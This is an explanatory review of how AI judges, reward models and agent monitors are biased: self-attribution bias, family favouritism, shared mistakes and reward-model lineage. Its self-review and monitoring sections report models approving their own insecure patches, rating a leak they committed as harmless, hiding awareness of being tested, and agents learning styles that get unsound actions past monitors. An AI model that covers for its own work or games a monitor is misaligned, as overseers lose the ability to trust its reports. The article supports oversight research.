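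Lamparth and Fein surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with all the evidence needed. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For another twelve, the published results showed better quality after training but did not include the effect on other biases. For the remaining thirteen, they did not include quality after training. The five include the projection method, which Lamparth and Fein had helped to develop. On general instructions, the responses that the Allen Institute's reward model selected after the length projection won only 46% of comparisons against those it selected before.

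Even this evidence covers only the biases on the list, and Lamparth and colleagues did not measure authorship. A reward model with a weaker length bias could depend more on one model's phrasing without anyone noticing. Adding similarity to several models' styles to the list would test for this. The nearest known case involving authorship is Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment. It involved no training, but shared opinion replaced style as the source of bias when the difference in style disappeared.

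### When an author's habits are part of the quality

Removing every trace of the author can make a judge worse. If the stronger author habitually checks results or states units, those habits help identify the author, but they are also part of why the answers are better, so a correction that removes them lowers the judge's accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues note that weakening the correction fixes overcorrection if the correction was only too strong, but generally not if it targeted something that is related to quality.

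Fein and colleagues ran into the first kind when they tried to stop reward models from favouring answers that state high confidence. In Skywork's Llama-based model, projecting out the full confidence component lowered the correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and whether it was right from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of the component left the correlation at 0.35. In Skywork's Qwen3 8B model, full removal raised it from 0.18 to 0.39, so the right amount to remove differs between reward models.

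Requiring authors to win equally often causes errors when one author's text is better more often. Suppose A's text is better in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and a developer insists that each author win half of them. The judge must then choose B's text 500 times, although it is better in only 200 pairs, so even a judge that recognises quality perfectly would be wrong 300 times. Penalising any correlation between authorship and reward also pushes the judge towards equal results. Reweighting the training pairs avoids this problem because it removes the reason to guess from the author's record without requiring equal results, so a judge that recognised quality perfectly would still get all 1,000 pairs right.

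## What follows for oversight when judge and judged are different models?

A developer can replace a biased judge instead of correcting it. The choice of judge now affects the oversight of AI agents as well as chatbot rankings. AI companies use agents to write code and run experiments, and they use other models to monitor those agents. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), these monitors, often built from the developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of the agents that AI companies use internally. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

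A monitor can be anything from the agent itself, later in the same conversation, to a model from another company. The likely errors differ:

| Judge | Likely error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Rates its own actions as safer and more correct than they are | A direct experiment, in which models rated the same actions in both kinds of conversation |
| Same model, fresh conversation | Repeats the belief behind a mistake, or favours its own style | With the wrong-answer control, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MMLU 19 points more support than other models' |
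| Same family | Favours its relatives' text | Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points more of the wins than other judges did |
| Teacher judging its student | Favours habits the student learned from it | Preference leakage, though it was near zero for one of the three pairs of teachers |
| Unrelated model | Misjudges unfamiliar text, and may still share mistakes | Good evidence of shared mistakes, little direct evidence about unfamiliar text |

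### A model reviewing its own work

Coding agents often review their own changes before anyone else sees them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether it matters where that review takes place. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three settings:

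- In a fresh conversation, the user shows the model an action and asks for a rating.
- In the previous-turn setting, the action appears earlier in the conversation as the assistant's own output, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn setting, the model produces the action and rates it in one response.

In the main test, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. Each project's own tests showed which patches worked. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.99 when it rated its patches in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn setting, and 0.89 in the same-turn setting. This means a random faulty patch outscores a random working one about 1% of the time in a fresh conversation and about 11% of the time when GPT-5 writes and rates the patch in the same turn.

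The AUROC fell because the ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones. An equal rise in all ratings would not have changed it. The drop also can't be due to GPT-5 being unable to detect the faults, since it detected them in the fresh conversation. But an AUROC of 0.99 suggests that most of these faults were easy to spot, so a fresh conversation may work less well on subtler ones.

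The bias also affected safety judgments. The researchers planted comments in code repositories that led models to write insecure patches, and kept the cases where this worked. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office where an agent could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 after apparently committing it. Large reversals like this were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

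Simply naming the author had little effect. Each model rated an insecure patch in fresh conversations that attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to no one, and its average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The researchers also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before answering, and the bias showed no steady trend.

Developers usually test monitors on a fixed collection of actions by people or other models, and these results suggest that such tests can overstate how well a model monitors itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. A developer who relied on that test would expect 0.99 from a self-monitor and get 0.89 or 0.92. That comparison changes the monitor as well as the author, but across the wider set of model pairs,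 the largest shifts also occurred mostly where a model rated its own work. The exception was a collection of risky computer tasks, where some bias appeared although the models had not produced the actions.

Khullar and colleagues think that models recognise their own answers in some way. Familiar wording could have the same effect without any recognition, and the experiments don't separate the two. Either way, a developer can address the bias by copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question in the same conversation, which can reuse work the model has already done. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long agent sessions is unknown.

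Some safety researchers worry that a model might deliberately cover for a copy of itself. Self-attribution bias can produce much the same behavior, and it occurs in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. Leniency in a self-monitor is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and a self-monitor can be unreliable even when collusion has been ruled out.

### Relatives in a fresh conversation

Moving the review to a fresh conversation removes the cue that the action is the judge's own, but the text is still familiar to the judge. Awuni and colleagues measured how much this familiarity could matter for judges from the same family. Their judges gave same-family answers an average log-probability per token 0.69 higher than other answers, which makes each token about twice as probable on average. Adjusting for this difference shrank the estimated family preference by 61%, and the rest was still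 statistically significant. Because this was a statistical adjustment and not an experiment, part of the 61% may come from something else that accompanies familiar wording.

Switching to an unrelated judge sometimes makes no difference. *User as Code* (2026) compares seven memory systems for AI assistants, using Gemini 3 Flash both to write the answers and to grade them. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded every answer again, and the rankings were identical on both benchmarks. But Gemini had written the answers for all seven systems, so any bonus for its style cancelled out, and the result is weak evidence about comparisons between models.

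### Training against a reward model from another line

If related models are biased judges of each other, a developer might prefer a reward model from another lineage. The reinforcement-learning experiment by Malik and colleagues is the best-known argument against this. They trained one model, an early version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters, against 17 reward models. Before this training, its average score on nine benchmarks was 54.1. They also had the reward models pick the best of 16 drafts by the same Tulu model. That test used a different set of benchmarks, so the last two columns below can't be compared with each other.

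| Reward models | Score on *RewardBench 2* | Tulu's score after training | Score when picking the best of 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with Tulu's preference data in their training | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's preference data | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
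| Three built on Tulu, deliberately made poor with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking drafts. Yet training against them raised Tulu's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the nine in the first row. One of the deliberately poor reward models did as well as the best Llama-based one. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the training against the Llama-based reward models with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

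The experiment doesn't show that a reward model cannot judge text from an unrelated model. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct are related, since both descend from the same Llama base model. The experiment included only reward models that split text into tokens the way Tulu does, which left out Qwen and Gemma. All the drafts in the best-of-16 test came from Tulu, so the Llama-based reward models could evidently judge Tulu's text. They failed only in training, during which Tulu's writing moved away from those drafts.

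The prompts also mattered. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those used to train Tulu, did worse than the rest. This difference in prompts can't explain the Llama-based results, because the training data for all three of those reward models included Tulu's. The scale of the rewards might explain them, since it affects how strongly training changes the model, but three reward models are too few to settle the cause.

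Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from the lineage of the model one wants to train, instead of downloading the top scorer. This worked in their setting. It also gives the reward model the slight preference for its own lineage that they found, and their benchmarks were not designed to measure how that preference affects the trained model's style.

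### Judges that make the same mistakes

An unrelated judge might be free of family loyalty and still miss an agent's mistakes because it would have made them too. To measure this, one can count the tasks on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compare the count with what chance would produce. Error consistency is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of such tasks and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if the models' mistakes were independent. Suppose an agent and its monitor are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 tasks. Independent mistakes would coincide on 10 tasks, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If both are in fact wrong on 50 tasks, then both are right on 850, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.90, and $k$ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

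*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure. Its version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This suits the study of judges, because a judge that shares a model's mistake will accept that answer but may reject a different wrong answer. CAPA also uses the probabilities models give each answer, not only their first choice.

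"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" tested 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. The multiple-choice answers showed how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the open answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

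Better models also tend to resemble capable judges more, so some of the correlation between similarity and judges' scores reflects accuracy. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and all remained statistically significant. These correlations don't have to come from authorship, since shared false beliefs would have the same effect. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it worse.

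Shared mistakes matter in training too. In another experiment, larger models trained on data labelled by small models. The larger models gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed more from those of the small models. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.35, even after adjusting for the gap in accuracy.

Stronger models may offer less of this variety. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer studies of judges have also found a lot of overlap between different companies' models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

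*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives an especially clear case. The error consistency between a Qwen judge with 27 billion parameters and a Gemma judge was 0.78. Between that Qwen judge and a smaller one, it was only 0.52. On 115 of the 124 claims that the larger Qwen judge and the Gemma judge both got wrong, they even gave the same wrong verdict. The next table applies these figures to the earlier example, in which agent and monitor are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 tasks:

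| Error consistency | Tasks on which both are wrong | Agent's mistakes that the monitor could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent mistakes) | 10 | 90 |
| 0.52 (two sizes of Qwen) | 57 | 43 |
| 0.78 (Qwen and Gemma) | 80 | 20 |

Adding judges helps less than it would if their votes were independent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. By the usual formula, $n$ equally correlated judges are worth $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. For nine judges to be worth two votes, $\rho$ must be about 0.44. A developer should therefore be much less confident in a unanimous vote from such a panel than in one from nine independent judges.

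Some of these shared mistakes may be faults in the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two specialised grading models made many of the same errors as general language models. It lists possible causes that its data cannot separate, including shared training, an overly literal reading of the grading rules, and unstated conventions that the human raters followed. If the raters did follow such conventions, the judges agree with each other partly because they read the rules as written.

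### A relative or a stranger

If a developer chooses a judge related to the model being judged, the judge may share that model's blind spots and favour its familiar style. There is no reason to expect this favouritism from an unrelated judge, but it may mark down sound work because the wording is unfamiliar, or fail to follow an unusual argument. Several experiments have measured favouritism among related models, whereas the unrelated judge's trouble with unfamiliar text is mostly inferred from the finding that judges tend to favour predictable text. People might cite the *RewardBench 2* experiment as evidence of that trouble, but it didn't include unrelated judges.

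When judges rank several companies' models, a bonus for their own family can change the order, so it makes sense to exclude judges related to any candidate or to represent every family equally among the judges. But a monitor that watches a single agent gives the same bonus to everything the agent does, so the larger danger is that it misses the same faults the agent misses.

A monitor's developer is therefore a poor guide to whether its mistakes will be independent of the agent's. It is better to give the candidate monitors and the agent the same questions with known answers and measure how often their mistakes coincide. Going by the fact-checking results above, a smaller Qwen model would have been a more independent check on the larger one than Gemma was. But the smaller model might also have made more mistakes, and a monitor that is often wrong is not an improvement even if its mistakes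 are independent.

When several models review a piece of work in turn, the last one deserves the most care. In one setup from the fact-checking study, larger Qwen models proposed verdicts and a smaller one audited them. The remaining errors had a consistency of 0.62 with those of the auditor's model and 0.34 with those of the proposers' model. With Gemma as the auditor, the figures were 0.65 and 0.54. In both cases, the errors that got through depended more on the auditor's weaknesses than on the proposers'.

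### What training does to a biased monitor

A style bonus that is harmless at first can become harmful once developers train the agent to score well with the monitor. Suppose a monitor rates actions for soundness, and the developer approves those that score at least 6.5. Sound actions score 8 on average and unsound ones 5, both with a standard deviation of 1, so about 7% of unsound actions pass. If training teaches the agent a style that adds one point to every score, the average unsound action scores 6, and 31% of them pass.

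The AUROC stays at 0.98 because the scores of sound and unsound actions both rose by one point, so a developer who tracked only AUROC would miss the change. In the self-review experiment, by contrast, the ratings separated good patches from bad ones less well. A test therefore needs to check both how well the scores separate sound actions from unsound ones and what share of unsound actions pass the threshold in use.

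Training can also change how closely the two models are related. If an agent is trained to satisfy an unrelated monitor that rewards text like its own, the agent picks up some of the monitor's habits, and the pair comes to resemble a teacher and a student. Preference leakage was fairly weak when students learned only from a teacher's choices, but longer training might strengthen it. A sensible precaution is to reserve at least one judge for evaluation only.

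### Why each new model needs a new test

Monitors have so far relied heavily on what agents write, including their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this evidence may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working more on monitors that inspect activations. Some of the company's monitors are already based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

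Natural language autoencoders also pair closely related models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

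The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, which is one reason the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A monitor that reads activations avoids some problems with polished text, but it may still learn something other than the target property, as the probes that learned their training instructions did. Nobody seems to have tested whether a reader built from a copy of the model inherits that model's blind spots.

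A monitor's test results apply only to the pair of models and the format tested. A new agent may write in a different style, share more of the monitor's mistakes or reveal less of its reasoning, and any of these can change the monitor's error rate even if the monitor stays the same. Replacing either model therefore calls for a new test, which should use the agent's own actions and present them the way the deployed system will.

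For code, this is fairly easy, because a program can check which patches work. For sabotage or deception, a developer may have almost no natural examples from the new agent and so have to use staged ones or examples from other models. Tests built on either can overstate a monitor's accuracy. Outside scrutiny could at least show which kinds of examples a company relied on. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of agents and would detect an agent operating without permission. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit such evaluators, and it proposes regularly published figures on how well it oversees its agents' actions.
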